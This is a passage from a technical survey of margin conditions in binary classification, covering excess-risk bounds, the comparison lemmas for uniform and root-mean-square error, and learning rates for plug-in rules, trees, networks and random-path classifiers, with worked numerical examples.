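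Some of the methods in the 1999 paper searched a finite list of regions whose fineness depended on α, which is normally unknown. Tsybakov showed in 2004 that for ρ below 1 a list chosen without using α achieves the same rate. He also gave a method that adapts to an unknown ρ, with a rate slower by a logarithmic factor. Mammen and Tsybakov concluded that plug-in rules could not be guaranteed such fast rates, but Audibert and Tsybakov later disproved this for smooth η.

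### When no case is close

Massart and Nédélec concentrated on the strong margin condition, which they found easier to interpret. They write it as

|2η(x) − 1| ≥ h for every x,

so that η is always at least h/2 away from 1/2. Every wrong decision then costs at least h, and the share of wrong decisions is at most the excess risk divided by h. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes the same condition by the largest probability β that a label differs from the optimal prediction, where h = 1 − 2β. If this probability never exceeds 25%, then h = 0.5 and the share of wrong decisions is at most twice the excess risk.

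Their bound for empirical risk minimisation uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension V, the largest number of cases that a class of rules can label in every possible way. For half-spaces in d dimensions, which are the rules that split the cases by a line, plane or hyperplane, V = d + 1. If the class contains the optimal rule, the excess risk is at most of the order of

(V/(n·h))·(1 + log(n·h²/V)) when h > √(V/n).

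For smaller h, it is at most of the order of √(V/n), the same as without a margin condition. With ten features and a million examples, V = 11 and √(V/n) is 0.0033. At h = 0.5 the new bound is 0.00024, again ignoring constants.

An earlier bound by Devroye and Lugosi also improved on √(V/n), but only when the optimal rule made few errors. Their bound is of order √(L₀·V/n), up to a logarithmic factor, where L₀ is the optimal rule's error rate. If each label has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, L₀ is 0.25 and √(L₀·V/n) is only half of √(V/n). Under Massart and Nédélec's bound, the same problem is nearly as easy as one without noise.

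They also showed how far the bound can be improved. For every class with V of at least 2, the worst-case excess risk is at least of the order of the smaller of √(V/n) and V/(n·h). The logarithm is necessary for some classes and not for others. It disappears if the class consists of all possible labelings of V fixed points. For half-spaces in two or more dimensions, it has to stay: the worst-case excess risk is at least of the order of

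(1 − h)·(d/(n·h))·(1 + log(n·h²/d)),

which for a fixed h between 0 and 1 is (log n)/n.

The logarithm arises because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from all the others, however many points there are. A learner that has to find the one point with a different label must therefore choose among arbitrarily many possibilities. Similarly, in a higher dimension d, a half-space can separate any group of up to d/2 points from the rest of a suitable arrangement.

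This lower bound applies to methods that must return a rule from the class. Hanneke and colleagues report that, with noise-free labels, a majority vote over several rules achieves V/n without the logarithm, but a majority vote over half-spaces need not be a half-space. For finite exponents, they proved in August 2026 that the logarithm is unnecessary even for methods that return a rule from the class. The optimal rate is (V/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)), and the result closed a gap open since Massart and Nédélec's paper. Their method sorts the cases into regions by how noisy the labels seem to be, and looks for one rule that does well in each region. Far from the cutoff, learning is fast enough that a logarithmic factor doesn't worsen the overall rate. Close to the cutoff, the worst-case bound has no such factor, and the margin condition ensures that few cases lie there.

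### Geometric margins and confident models

A support vector machine separates two groups of training cases by the line or hyperplane that leaves the widest gap between them. This gap, a distance between feature values in a sample, is also called the margin. Tsybakov contrasts such data-dependent margins with his condition, which concerns the joint distribution of cases and labels.

Either kind of margin can be present without the other. If η jumps from 10% to 90% at a line and cases lie right up to the line, the strong margin condition holds but the geometric gap is zero. Two clusters of cases may also lie far apart, with a true probability of 49% in one and 51% in the other. A line midway between them is far from every case, but all the true probabilities are within one point of the cutoff.

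The margin condition restricts the true probability η, not the estimate η̂, so a model's confidence doesn't show that the condition holds. A model may estimate 1% or 99% for every case when the true probabilities are all close to 50%. A histogram of its estimates would then show an empty band around the cutoff, even though the true probabilities lie in that band. An underconfident model can be wrong in the other direction, with estimates of 49% and 51% where the true probabilities are 10% and 90%.

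Since η depends on what x records, the exponent does too. Suppose a bank's cutoff is a default probability of 5% and, based on a short form, every applicant has a probability of 10%. All applicants are then five percentage points from the cutoff. If a longer form divides them equally into groups with probabilities of 5.1% and 14.9%, half are only 0.1 points from the cutoff. The longer form is more informative, but guaranteeing that every decision is correct requires far more accurate estimates.

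## 2005 to 2007: what a small error costs under a margin condition

The margin condition also tightens the excess-risk bound for a single fixed estimate, whatever method produced it. Audibert and Tsybakov proved two such inequalities, which they called comparison lemmas, first in a 2005 preprint, *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*, and then in the 2007 paper. One lemma uses the uniform error of the estimate, and the other uses its root-mean-square error or a similar average. The resulting bounds differ greatly even when the two errors are equal.

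Both lemmas use a cutoff of 1/2, but the proofs work for any cutoff c if the loss L replaces the factor 2. *Minimax optimal subgroup identification* (Bonvini, Kennedy and Keele, 2023) restates them this way for the medical problem of finding the patients for whom the effect of a treatment exceeds a chosen level.

### When every estimate is accurate

Suppose that no estimate is off by more than ε. By the argument behind the basic inequality, a decision can then be wrong only where η(x) is within ε of c. Under the margin condition at most C₀·ε^α of the cases are that close, ties aside, so

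share of wrong decisions ≤ C₀·ε^α.

Each wrong decision costs L·|η(x) − c|, which is at most L·ε. Hence

excess risk ≤ L·C₀·ε^(1+α),

which is 2·C₀·ε^(1+α) in the classical setting. The basic inequality gives L·ε. The margin condition multiplies this by C₀·ε^α, the largest share of cases that can lie within ε of the cutoff.

As a running example, let η be uniform between 0 and 1 and let the cutoff be 1/2. A fraction 2t of cases then lies within t of the cutoff, so α = 1 and C₀ = 2. If the estimate of η is off by at most 0.01 everywhere, at most 2% of decisions are wrong and the excess risk is at most 0.0004. The basic inequality gives a bound of 0.02, fifty times as large.

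The actual excess risk may be even lower. If every estimate is exactly 0.01 too high, the rule errs only on cases with true probabilities between 49% and 50%. These make up 1% of all cases, and the average excess risk among them is 0.01, so the overall excess risk is 0.0001. The bound is four times as large because it allows for errors on both sides of the cutoff and assumes the maximum excess risk for each. Other distributions with the same α and C₀ reach the bound. For example, if 2% of cases have a true probability of exactly 49% and no others are as close to the cutoff, estimating 50% for each of them gives an excess risk of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.

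Under the strong margin condition, a uniform error smaller than the distance t₀ leaves no wrong decisions at all, apart from ties.

At a low cutoff, C₀ can be large, and the margin condition then helps only when the error is much smaller. Suppose again that the cutoff is 1%, with L = 100 and b = 1, and that 90% of cases have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2%, while the rest are above 3%. Then α = 1 and C₀ = 90. With a uniform error of 0.1 percentage points, up to 9% of decisions may be wrong and the excess risk is at most 0.009 per case, compared with 0.1 from the basic inequality. With a uniform error of one percentage point (0.01, as in the running example), the bound is 0.9 and the basic inequality gives 1. Neither bound is useful, because blocking every case has an excess risk of only 0.225.

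*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) applies the same argument to a rule that acts when a score, the estimated gain minus a weighted estimate of harm, reaches a cutoff. If the error in the score never exceeds δ, the rule can differ from the ideal one only where the true score is within δ of the cutoff. A margin condition on the true score then limits how often it falls that close.

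A margin condition holds at a particular cutoff, but some analyses use several. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) applies a cutoff to the probability that a person receives a treatment. According to the paper, a margin condition would help if the uniform error shrank faster than n^(−1/(2α)), where n is the number of observations. The share of wrongly sorted people, C₀·ε^α, would then be negligible next to the usual sampling error of n^(−1/2). The paper does not rely on such a condition, because researchers want results at many cutoffs and a strong condition is unlikely to hold at all of them. A condition with an exponent of 1 is more plausible. Bonvini and colleagues point out that it holds whenever the quantity compared with the cutoff has a bounded density. In the running example, the condition holds at every cutoff with α = 1 and C₀ = 2, but no cutoff allows a larger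 exponent.

### When only the root-mean-square error is small

Now suppose we know only the root-mean-square error, E. Some estimates may be off by much more than E, so wrong decisions can occur far from the cutoff. Audibert and Tsybakov pick a distance t and treat the cases within t of the cutoff separately from those farther away. In both groups, the loss from a wrong decision is at most L times the error of the estimate.

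The near cases make up at most C₀·t^α of the total. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their errors contribute at most E·√(C₀·t^α) to the average error. A far case can be decided wrongly only if its error exceeds t. An error larger than t is smaller than its own square divided by t, so these errors contribute at most E²/t. Together,

excess risk ≤ L·( E·√(C₀·t^α) + E²/t ) for every t > 0.

A larger t makes the first term bigger and the second smaller. The sum is smallest when t^(1+α/2) = 2E/(α·√C₀), which gives

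excess risk ≤ L·K·E^(2(1+α)/(2+α)),

where K = (1 + α/2)·(2/α)^(α/(2+α))·C₀^(1/(2+α)). Devroye and colleagues split the cases in the same way to prove Theorem 6.5, but without a limit on the near cases they obtained no rate. The method is still in use: *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) proves a general version for rules that choose a treatment by an estimated score.

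In the running example, the exponent is 4/3 and the bound is 4.76·E^(4/3). With a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the best t is about 0.058. The near cases then contribute 0.0068 and the far cases 0.0034, for a total of 0.0103. That total is about half the basic inequality's bound and 26 times the bound for a uniform error of 0.01.

Wrong decisions are still possible here under the strong margin condition. If no case lies within t₀ of the cutoff, the near term disappears and the excess risk is at most L·E²/t₀. With t₀ = 0.1, E = 0.01 and L = 2, this bound is 0.002. An estimate reaches it if it is exact for 99% of cases and off by 0.1, just enough to cross the cutoff, for the remaining 1%.

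Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, adapt the second lemma to economics, where researchers estimate the effects of many schools or teachers at once. For α = 1 their bound is 6·(C₀/4)^(1/3)·E^(4/3), the same as the one above with L = 2. They conclude that an analyst picking out underperforming schools can focus on making the mean squared error small, because the loss from misclassification vanishes faster than the root-mean-square error.

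This is right about the rate, but the bound may not help at a given level of accuracy. For α = 1 it is smaller than the basic inequality's bound only if E is below 4/(27·C₀), which is 0.074 in the running example. Hull and Kolesár estimate that the true effects of elementary schools in Charlotte, North Carolina, have a standard deviation of 0.109, measured in standard deviations of test scores. Their figures imply a root-mean-square error of about 0.046 after they pull the noisy estimates towards the average. If the true effects follow a normal curve centred on the cutoff, C₀ is about 7.3. The lemma then gives a bound of 0.12, and the basic inequality gives 0.09. The margin condition would improve the guarantee only if the root-mean-square error fell below 0.020.

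### Errors placed at the cutoff

The bound of 0.0103 in the running example is not much too pessimistic. Take every case within t of the cutoff and move its estimate just across. A case with a true probability of 47% gets an estimate of 50%, for instance, and one with 53% gets an estimate just below 50%. Leave all other estimates exact. A case at distance u from the cutoff then has an error of u, or barely more, and the mean squared error is

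∫ u² du from −t to t = 2t³/3.

Setting this equal to E² = 0.0001 gives t ≈ 0.053. The rule gets all of these cases wrong, and they make up 10.6% of its decisions. The excess risk is 2t² ≈ 0.0056, more than half of the bound. A constant bias of 0.01 has the same root-mean-square error, but it flips only 1% of decisions and its excess risk is 0.0001, less than a fiftieth as much.

In the example, no other pattern of errors with this root-mean-square error adds more to the loss. Flipping the decision at distance u requires a squared error of at least u² and adds 2u to the loss. The added loss per unit of squared error is therefore at most 2/u, which is greatest for the cases nearest the cutoff. The construction also shows that the exponent in the lemma cannot be improved. If the share of cases within t of the cutoff is exactly C₀·t^α for small t, then moving all of them across the cutoff produces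 an excess risk proportional to E^(2(1+α)/(2+α)).

Large errors do less harm for the same root-mean-square error, at least when the cutoff is 1/2. Suppose the estimate is just below 50% for some cases that are almost certain to have label 1. Each of these errors is about 0.5, so they can affect only 0.04% of cases if E is to stay at 0.01. Each raises the probability of misclassifying that case by nearly 1, so the excess risk is about 0.0004. An error of 3.2 points on every case between 80% and 90% also gives E = 0.01, but it changes no decisions.

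If we know only the average error, the margin condition does not help. Moving every case within t = 0.1 of the cutoff just across it produces an average error of t² = 0.01, flips 20% of decisions, and gives an excess risk of 0.02, which is the limit set by the basic inequality.

Audibert and Tsybakov's second lemma applies when error is measured by the p-th root of the mean p-th power of the errors, for any p ≥ 1. The exponent in the bound is p(1+α)/(p+α), which equals 1 for the average error (p = 1) and approaches 1 + α, the exponent for the uniform error, as p grows. The table compares four measures in the running example, each equal to 0.01. The last two columns describe the most harmful pattern of errors.

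| Measure equal to 0.01 | Bound on excess risk | Largest possible excess risk | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.02 | 0.02 | 20% |
| Root-mean-square error (p = 2) | 0.0103 | 0.0056 | 10.6% |
| Fourth-power error (p = 4) | 0.0032 | 0.0018 | 6.0% |
| Uniform error | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 2% |

The second lemma bounds only the excess risk, but a limit on the share of wrong decisions follows in two ways. One is to insert the bound into the inequality from the previous section, which limits wrong decisions by excess risk. Pentacaput (2011), in *Optimal exponential bounds on the accuracy of classification*, gives a version of that inequality which allows up to 20% wrong decisions in the running example when E = 0.01. It is better to split the cases directly. A wrong decision is either within t of the cutoff or has an error larger than t, and at most E²/t² of cases have such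 an error. Hence

share of wrong decisions ≤ C₀·t^α + E²/t².

With t = 0.046, the right side is 13.9%, fairly close to the true maximum of 10.6%. Pentacaput also uses the indirect argument for the uniform error and obtains 2·C₀·ε^α, whereas Audibert and Tsybakov's direct argument gives C₀·ε^α.

The effect is stronger at a low cutoff. In the earlier example with a 1% cutoff, 90% of the cases are spread evenly between 0 and 2%. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 percentage points can flip 29% of decisions, with an excess risk of 0.047 per case. A uniform error of the same size flips at most 9%, with an excess risk of at most 0.009. A root-mean-square error of 0.55 points can move all the cases below 2% across the cutoff. The rule then gets 90% of its decisions wrong, and its excess risk is 0.45, twice that of blocking everything.

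Few models would have errors exactly like these, because every error near the cutoff would have to point in the harmful direction. If the directions were random, about half of the errors would leave the decision unchanged, and in the running example 5.3% of decisions would flip instead of 10.6%. Audibert and Tsybakov write that the second lemma is "not the right tool" for finding how fast plug-in rules learn. For the estimators they study, large errors are very rare at every single x, so they cannot concentrate at the cutoff. When only a model's root-mean-square error is known, that argument is unavailable, and the second lemma is close to the best possible guarantee.

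### How hard a uniform bound is to get

The uniform error gives by far the best guarantee, but it is also the hardest of these measures to control. Hull and Kolesár note more generally that machine learning methods tuned by cross-validation aim for good average performance, and that guarantees for every unit, including unusual ones, are harder to obtain.

Data cannot supply a useful bound without assumptions about η. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies intervals that must contain the true probability for at least 90% of new cases, whatever the distribution. This is a weaker requirement than a uniform bound, since the intervals may miss some cases. Assuming that no case recurs, as with continuous measurements, Barber proves a lower limit on the average length of such intervals that more data cannot reduce. If the true probability is 50%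 everywhere, the average length is at least 0.9. If it is 1% everywhere, the average length is at least 0.05, which is five times the probability. When the intervals must cover 99% of cases, the limit for a true probability of 1% rises to 0.5.

Very different functions η can produce the same data. In one population, every case has a 1% probability of harm. In another, 1% of cases are certain to end in harm and the rest carry no risk, with no pattern to tell them apart. If each x occurs only once, samples from the two populations look the same, with about 1% of outcomes harmful and scattered at random. An interval that is valid for both populations has to allow for probabilities of 0%, 1% and 100%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the difficulty as the impossibility of certifying, from a finite sample, that the function generating it is smooth.

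Audibert and Tsybakov note that when η is β-smooth and cases are reasonably dense throughout their region, suitable estimators have a uniform error that is larger than their root-mean-square error by only a logarithmic factor. But someone has to choose β in advance. Barber reviews results showing that if η is smoother than the assumed minimum, a confidence interval at a given point cannot become narrower to take advantage of this and still be valid for the roughest functions allowed. Some adaptation is possible, up to twice the assumed smoothness, if the intervals have to hold at most points rather than at every point.

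For neural networks, the gap between average and uniform accuracy can be very large. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 exact values of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as much. They also studied targets that are themselves networks with 15 inputs and seven layers, each at most 45 units wide, with coefficients no larger than 2. They proved that any learning method would need more samples than there are atoms in the universe to guarantee a uniform error of 1/1024 for every such target. For the root-mean-square error, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

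The proof uses functions that are zero everywhere except for one narrow spike. A fairly small network can represent such a function, and the spike may fall between all the samples, in which case the learner cannot distinguish the function from one that is zero throughout. A narrow spike hardly affects the average error, but its full height counts towards the uniform error. In experiments by Berner and colleagues, the largest errors came from spikes in the target that no sample had hit. Grohs and Voigtlaender had already shown, in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021), that a uniform error of ε can require on the order of ε^(−d) samples in d dimensions, even for functions that networks approximate very well. With ten inputs and ε = 0.01, that is 10^20 samples, ignoring constants.

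These are worst-case results. Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical targets are as difficult, and say that extra knowledge about the target may remove the problem. But their learner is given exact values of the function, whereas a model of harm is trained only on whether harm occurred.

A uniform bound is stronger than necessary. The first lemma still holds if errors far from the cutoff are larger than ε, provided each is smaller than the distance from η(x) to c, because such errors never change a decision. Bonvini and colleagues note that the function may be very complex far from the cutoff, as long as it is easy to estimate near it.

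We can also allow for a few exceptions. Suppose the error is at most ε except on a share s of the cases, where it may be anything. An exceptional case costs at most L times the larger of c and 1 − c, so

excess risk ≤ L·C₀·ε^(1+α) + s·L·max(c, 1 − c).

In the running example with ε = 0.01, the first term is 0.0004. If one case in a thousand is an exception, the second term is 0.001, so the exceptions may add more excess risk than all the other cases together.

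At the 1% cutoff, with ε equal to 0.1 percentage points, the first term is 0.009 and the loss on an exception can be as high as 99, so the second term is larger than the first once more than one case in 11,000 is an exception. An exception rate of one in 10,000 would add at most 0.01 percentage points to the model's average error, but it could more than double the bound on the excess risk.

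## 2005 to 2026: how fast excess risk falls as data grow

With many learning methods, large errors are too rare to concentrate at the cutoff, so the excess risk falls faster than the second comparison lemma suggests. Audibert and Tsybakov used this fact to refute two conjectures prompted by earlier work on the margin condition. One was that excess risk can fall no faster than 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The other was that plug-in rules generally learn more slowly than empirical risk minimisation.

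### Slicing the cases by distance

The argument needs an estimator whose large errors are exponentially rare. At every x, the chance that the estimate is off by δ or more must be at most

C₁·exp(−C₂·a·δ²) for every δ > 0,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and a grows with n. The typical error is then about 1/√a. For example, if we estimate η(x) by the share of harmful outcomes among m cases with the same true probability, Hoeffding's inequality gives this bound with a = m. The condition applies to each x separately. In any one training set some estimates may still be far off, so the condition is weaker than a bound on the uniform error.

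The proof sorts the cases into slices by the distance of η from the cutoff. The first slice contains the cases within δ = 1/√a, the next those between δ and 2δ, the next those between 2δ and 4δ, and so on. Take the slice that ends at distance r = 2^j·δ. By the margin condition it contains at most a share C₀·r^α of the cases, and a wrong decision there costs at most L·r. The slice begins at r/2, so a wrong decision requires an error of at least r/2, which has a probability of at most C₁·exp(−C₂·4^(j−1)). Multiplying the three gives the most that this slice can add to the excess risk:

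L·C₀·C₁·δ^(1+α) · 2^(j(1+α))·exp(−C₂·4^(j−1)).

As j increases, the exponential factor shrinks much faster than the power of 2 grows. All the slices together therefore add only a constant times δ^(1+α), and averaged over training sets,

excess risk ≤ C·a^(−(1+α)/2).

The typical error 1/√a appears here with the exponent 1 + α, as the uniform error does in the first comparison lemma.

In the running example from the previous section, η is uniform between 0 and 1 and the cutoff is 1/2. Suppose the error at each x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. The slices then contribute as follows.

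| Distance of η from the cutoff | Share of cases | Chance of a wrong decision at the near edge | Share of the excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 point | 2% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 to 2 points | 2% | 16% | 40% |
| 2 to 4 points | 4% | 2.3% | 8% |
| 4 to 8 points | 8% | 0.003% | 0.01% |

The total excess risk is 0.0001, and the rule gets 0.8% of its decisions wrong. The most harmful pattern of errors in the previous section had the same root-mean-square error, 0.01, but an excess risk of 0.0056.

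### The rate for a smooth η

For a β-smooth η in d dimensions, Audibert and Tsybakov estimate η(x) by fitting a polynomial to the outcomes within a distance of about n^(−1/(2β+d)). They assume that the density of cases lies between two positive constants throughout the region where cases occur, and that this region has no thin spikes. The estimator then satisfies the exponential bound with a = n^(2β/(2β+d)), so the excess risk falls at least as fast as

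n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

At α = 0, this rate follows from the basic inequality. At α = 1, the usual value when η crosses the cutoff steadily, the exponent doubles.

| Smoothness β | Dimensions d | Margin exponent α | Rate | Value at a million examples, ignoring constants | Increase in data that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | n^(−2/5) | 0.004 | 5.7 times |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | n^(−4/5) | 0.000016 | 2.4 times |
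| 1 | 10 | 0 | n^(−1/12) | 0.32 | 4,096 times |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | n^(−1/6) | 0.1 | 64 times |

The rate is faster than n^(−1/2) when αβ > d/2, so with α = 1 and ten dimensions, η must have more than five derivatives. The margin condition improves the rate in every row where it applies, but learning in many dimensions is still difficult.

### Rates faster than 1/n

The formula gives a rate faster than 1/n when αβ > β + d. The published condition, αβ > d, is too weak, since α = 1.5 and β = d = 1 satisfy it but give a rate of only n^(−5/6). To show that rates faster than 1/n are possible, Audibert and Tsybakov use η(x) = 1/2 − C·‖x‖² on a ball, which equals 1/2 only at the center. Its margin exponent α is d/2, and β can be as large as we like. With d = 10 and β = 10, the rate is n^(−2), so doubling the data divides the bound by four.

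However, the optimal rule in this example predicts label 0 everywhere except at a single point. Always predicting 0 does equally well, so the learner only has to find out that it can ignore x.

The formula gives a rate faster than 1/n only if η does not cross the cutoff inside the region where cases occur. Suppose β is at least 1 and η does cross there. Because the slope of η is limited, on any line through the crossing η stays within t of the cutoff over a length of at least t divided by the maximum slope. The share of cases with η within t of the cutoff is then at least proportional to t, which rules out any α above 1. For β below 1, η can change more abruptly, and α can be at most 1/β. In both cases, the formula gives a rate slower than 1/n.

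The first conjecture is therefore false, but the counterexamples are narrow. If the right decision changes within a connected region of the data, η must cross the cutoff there, and for β ≥ 1 the best rate the theorem can then guarantee is n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

### Exponential rates

Under the strong margin condition with distance t₀, a decision can be wrong only if the estimate is off by more than t₀, so in the classical setting the excess risk is at most the probability of an error that large. The estimator can therefore average over a fixed small neighbourhood, chosen so that differences between neighbours shift the estimate by less than t₀, and does not have to become more and more precise. More data then reduce only the chance error.

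Suppose η(x) is 60% and we estimate it by the share of label 1 among m neighbours with the same true probability. The share falls below 1/2 with probability at most exp(−0.02·m), which is 14% for 100 neighbours and about two in a billion for 1,000. Since the number of neighbours grows in proportion to n, the excess risk falls exponentially in n. Audibert and Tsybakov prove this for any positive β, however small. They credit Koltchinskii and Beznosova with an earlier version for β = 1.

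Exponential decay may begin only at very large sample sizes. Suppose cases fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, η differs between any two cases by at most the distance between them, and t₀ = 0.1. The neighbours must then lie within about 0.1 of x, which is true of roughly one case in 10^10. Ignoring constants, the bound is useless below about 10^12 examples.

A smooth η also cannot jump over the forbidden band around the cutoff, so if some cases lie above the band and others below it, a gap with no cases must separate them. Because of this gap, exponential rates do not contradict Massart and Nédélec's lower bound of (log n)/n for half-spaces, which holds under the same margin condition. Their bound allows η to jump at the boundary with cases right up to it, so a learner has to locate the boundary exactly, whereas any boundary inside an empty gap works. In their 2005 preprint,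 Audibert and Tsybakov left open whether empirical risk minimisation could also beat 1/n. In the 2007 paper, they cite the lower bound and conclude that it cannot when the only assumption besides the margin condition concerns the shape of the region.

### Sparse data and lower bounds

The rates so far require cases to be reasonably dense everywhere. If the density has an upper limit but may come arbitrarily close to zero, the best possible rate is

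n^(−β(1+α)/((2+α)β+d)),

which is always slower than 1/n. With α = β = d = 1, it is n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−2/3).

Audibert and Tsybakov reach this rate with a hybrid of the two approaches. They make a finite list of functions, at least one of which is close to η everywhere, turn each function into a plug-in rule, and pick the rule with the fewest training errors. The method works for any distribution of cases within a bounded region, although Kohler and Krzyżak point out that it is hard to compute. Since the hybrid is itself a form of empirical risk minimisation, the second conjecture was wrong to compare the two approaches. The rate depends on whether we assume that η is smooth or that the region where η exceeds 1/2 has a simple shape.

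The matching lower bounds apply to every classifier and adapt Yang's construction. The earlier example, with a million training examples and 100 cells at 50.25% or 49.75%, violates a margin condition with α = 1 and a fixed constant, because all the cases move closer to the cutoff as the bumps shrink. If instead only one cell has a bump and η is exactly 1/2 in the other 99, the share of cases close to the cutoff, excluding ties, is 1%, so the condition holds with C₀ = 4. Both decisions are equally good in the tied cells, so the excess risk falls to a hundredth, from 0.0015 to 0.000015. With eight times as much data, the adversary uses 200 cells and one bump half as high, and the excess risk falls to a quarter, which matches the n^(−2/3) rate.

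When the density may be low, the adversary can do better by spreading a few percent of the cases thinly over a large region full of bumps and making the rest ties somewhere else. Each bump then has fewer examples, so it can be higher without becoming detectable. With α = β = d = 1 and a million examples, the adversary can use about 32 cells with 1,000 examples each. These cells hold about 3% of all cases. Ignoring constants, the excess risk is of the order of 0.001, compared with 0.0001 when the density has a lower limit.

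The lower bound for dense data covers only αβ ≤ d. It therefore confirms the n^(−1/6) rate in the table above but not the n^(−4/5) rate, where αβ = 2 and d = 1, or any of the rates faster than 1/n.

### Neighbours, trees and networks

Simpler methods than polynomial fitting achieve the same rate when β is at most 1. Kohler and Krzyżak study three: averaging the outcomes within a fixed distance of x, in the same grid cell as x, or among the k nearest neighbours of x. If the density of cases has a positive lower limit, the first two methods achieve the rate n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)). The nearest-neighbour method achieves it up to a logarithmic factor, with k of order log²(n)·n^(2β/(2β+d)). No upper limit on the density is needed.

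Without any condition on the density, the rate for the first two methods is n^(−β(1+α)/((3+α)β+d)). This is slower than the hybrid's rate, but the rules are easy to compute. The rate also improves on the one from the second comparison lemma whenever αd > 2. The table compares the results for β = 1, d = 10 and α = 1.

| Method | Density of cases | Rate | Increase in data that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
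| Second comparison lemma with the best root-mean-square error | any | n^(−1/9) | 512 times |
| Local averages | any | n^(−1/7) | 128 times |
| Hybrid | any | n^(−2/13) | 91 times |
| Local averages or polynomials | positive lower limit | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |

Analyses that use the root-mean-square error have also understated how fast the excess risk of other methods falls. Blanchard, Lugosi and Vayatis proved a rate of n^(−4/9) at α = 1 for a form of boosting, which combines many simple rules, when x is a single number and η has bounded variation. Audibert and Tsybakov observe that the second lemma gives the same rate for any plug-in rule with a good root-mean-square error. Their hybrid can achieve a rate arbitrarily close to n^(−1/2).

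Decision trees split the cases by one feature at a time and give every case in a final group, or leaf, the same label. Finding the tree with the fewest training errors is computationally hard, but recent optimisation methods have made it feasible in practice. Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, bound the excess risk of the best-fitting tree with at most M leaves by a constant times

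(excess risk of the best possible tree with M leaves) + (M·log(n·d)/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)).

The logarithm comes from the number of ways to divide the data, which is at most (n·d)^M. With 10 leaves, 100 features and 100,000 examples, the second term is 0.040 for α = 0 and 0.014 for α = 1, ignoring constants. The first term doesn't depend on n, so more data help only until the limit on the number of leaves becomes the main source of error.

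If the number of leaves grows suitably with the data, the rate depends on how many features matter. Xu and colleagues let η follow different smooth functions in different parts of the feature space, each depending on at most s of the d features. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess risk falls like

n^(−β(1+α)/((2+α)β+s)),

where β is at most 1 and is an average of the smoothness in different directions. This is Audibert and Tsybakov's rate for sparse data with s in place of d. With 100 features of which two matter, β = 1 and α = 1, it is n^(−2/5), while the original formula with d = 100 gives n^(−2/103). A lower bound matches the rate up to logarithms under additional conditions, such as parts of similar size. These results are for the tree that minimises training errors (with a penalty for leaves in the second result). They do not cover trees grown one split at a time, which is how most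 software builds them.

The slicing argument requires large errors to be rare at each x, which a bound on a neural network's average error does not guarantee. Meng and Reiß describe a 2026 result by Zhao, Fan and Liu on classifying random paths with networks that estimate an s-smooth function of d variables. The bound on the excess risk is about n^(−s/(2s+d)), which is no better than the estimation rate. Denis, Dion-Blanc and Liu (2026), in *Who Drives the System?*, also get a slow rate, close to N^(−1/6), without a margin condition. They classify a system of N interacting particles from the path of a single particle, after training on two systems of each kind.

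### Random paths with a derived exponent

For some models of random paths, the margin condition follows from the model. When the two groups of paths are equally common, η is within a small distance t of 1/2 only if the log-likelihood ratio of the two groups is within about 4t of zero. If the log-likelihood ratio has a bounded density near zero, the share of paths with η this close to 1/2 is at most proportional to t, so the margin condition holds with α = 1.

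Meng and Reiß derive this for paths whose drift, the systematic part of the movement, is a constant multiple of the current value. If the two constants differ by Δ, the excess risk of the plug-in rule is at most of the order of

(log n)³/(n·Δ).

When Δ is too small for this bound to help, a second one of order (log n)^(3/2)/√n applies. In simulations with Δ = 10 and 10,000 training paths per group, the excess risk was about 0.0000001, while the first bound gives about 0.008, ignoring constants. For Δ between 0.5 and 10, the simulated excess risk fell roughly like 1/n, as predicted. But for Δ below about 1, it shrank as the groups became more alike, whereas the first bound grows, because mistakes between nearly identical groups are common but add very little to the excess risk.

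If the constants are replaced by functions of time with smoothness s, the rate is n^(−2s/(2s+1)) up to logarithms, which is again the square of the estimation error. This requires further conditions, and Meng and Reiß give two examples where they fail. In the first, the difference between the two functions jumps from positive to negative halfway through and averages zero. The share of paths within t of the cutoff is then at least of order t·log(1/t), so α = 1 just fails. In simulations with 500 to 10,000 paths, the excess risk fell roughly like n^(−0.7). In the second, the average difference is always 1, but at least 37.5% of paths have a true probability within a band around 1/2 that can be arbitrarily narrow, so no single constant C₀ works for all versions of the example, whatever the positive exponent.

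A drift that depends on the current position in an unknown way is harder to analyse. Ella-Mintsa (2026), in *Minimax convergence rates of a binary plug-in type classification procedure*, derives α = 1 for this case, provided that the two drifts differ at the starting point and are zero outside a bounded interval. The size of the random movements must also be known. For drifts with smoothness β of at least 1, the excess risk with N training paths is at most of the order of

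log⁴(N)·N^(−2β/(2β+1)),

and no classifier can improve on N^(−2β/(2β+1)) in the worst case. A path has infinitely many coordinates, but the rate is that of a one-dimensional problem because each unknown drift is a function of one variable. Like Audibert and Tsybakov, Ella-Mintsa relies on exponentially rare errors, and chose an estimator built from local averages because such a bound is available for it.

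The logarithmic factor greatly weakens the fast bound. With β = 2 and a million paths, N^(−4/5) is 0.000016, but log⁴(N) is about 36,000, so the bound is 0.58, ignoring constants. The slow rate N^(−2/5), which needs no margin condition, gives 0.004. The fast bound is smaller only beyond about 3·10^15 paths.

### What the data say about the exponent

Deriving the exponent from a model replaces one assumption with another, since the model may be wrong. The constant also remains unknown, because in both path models it depends on the true drifts.

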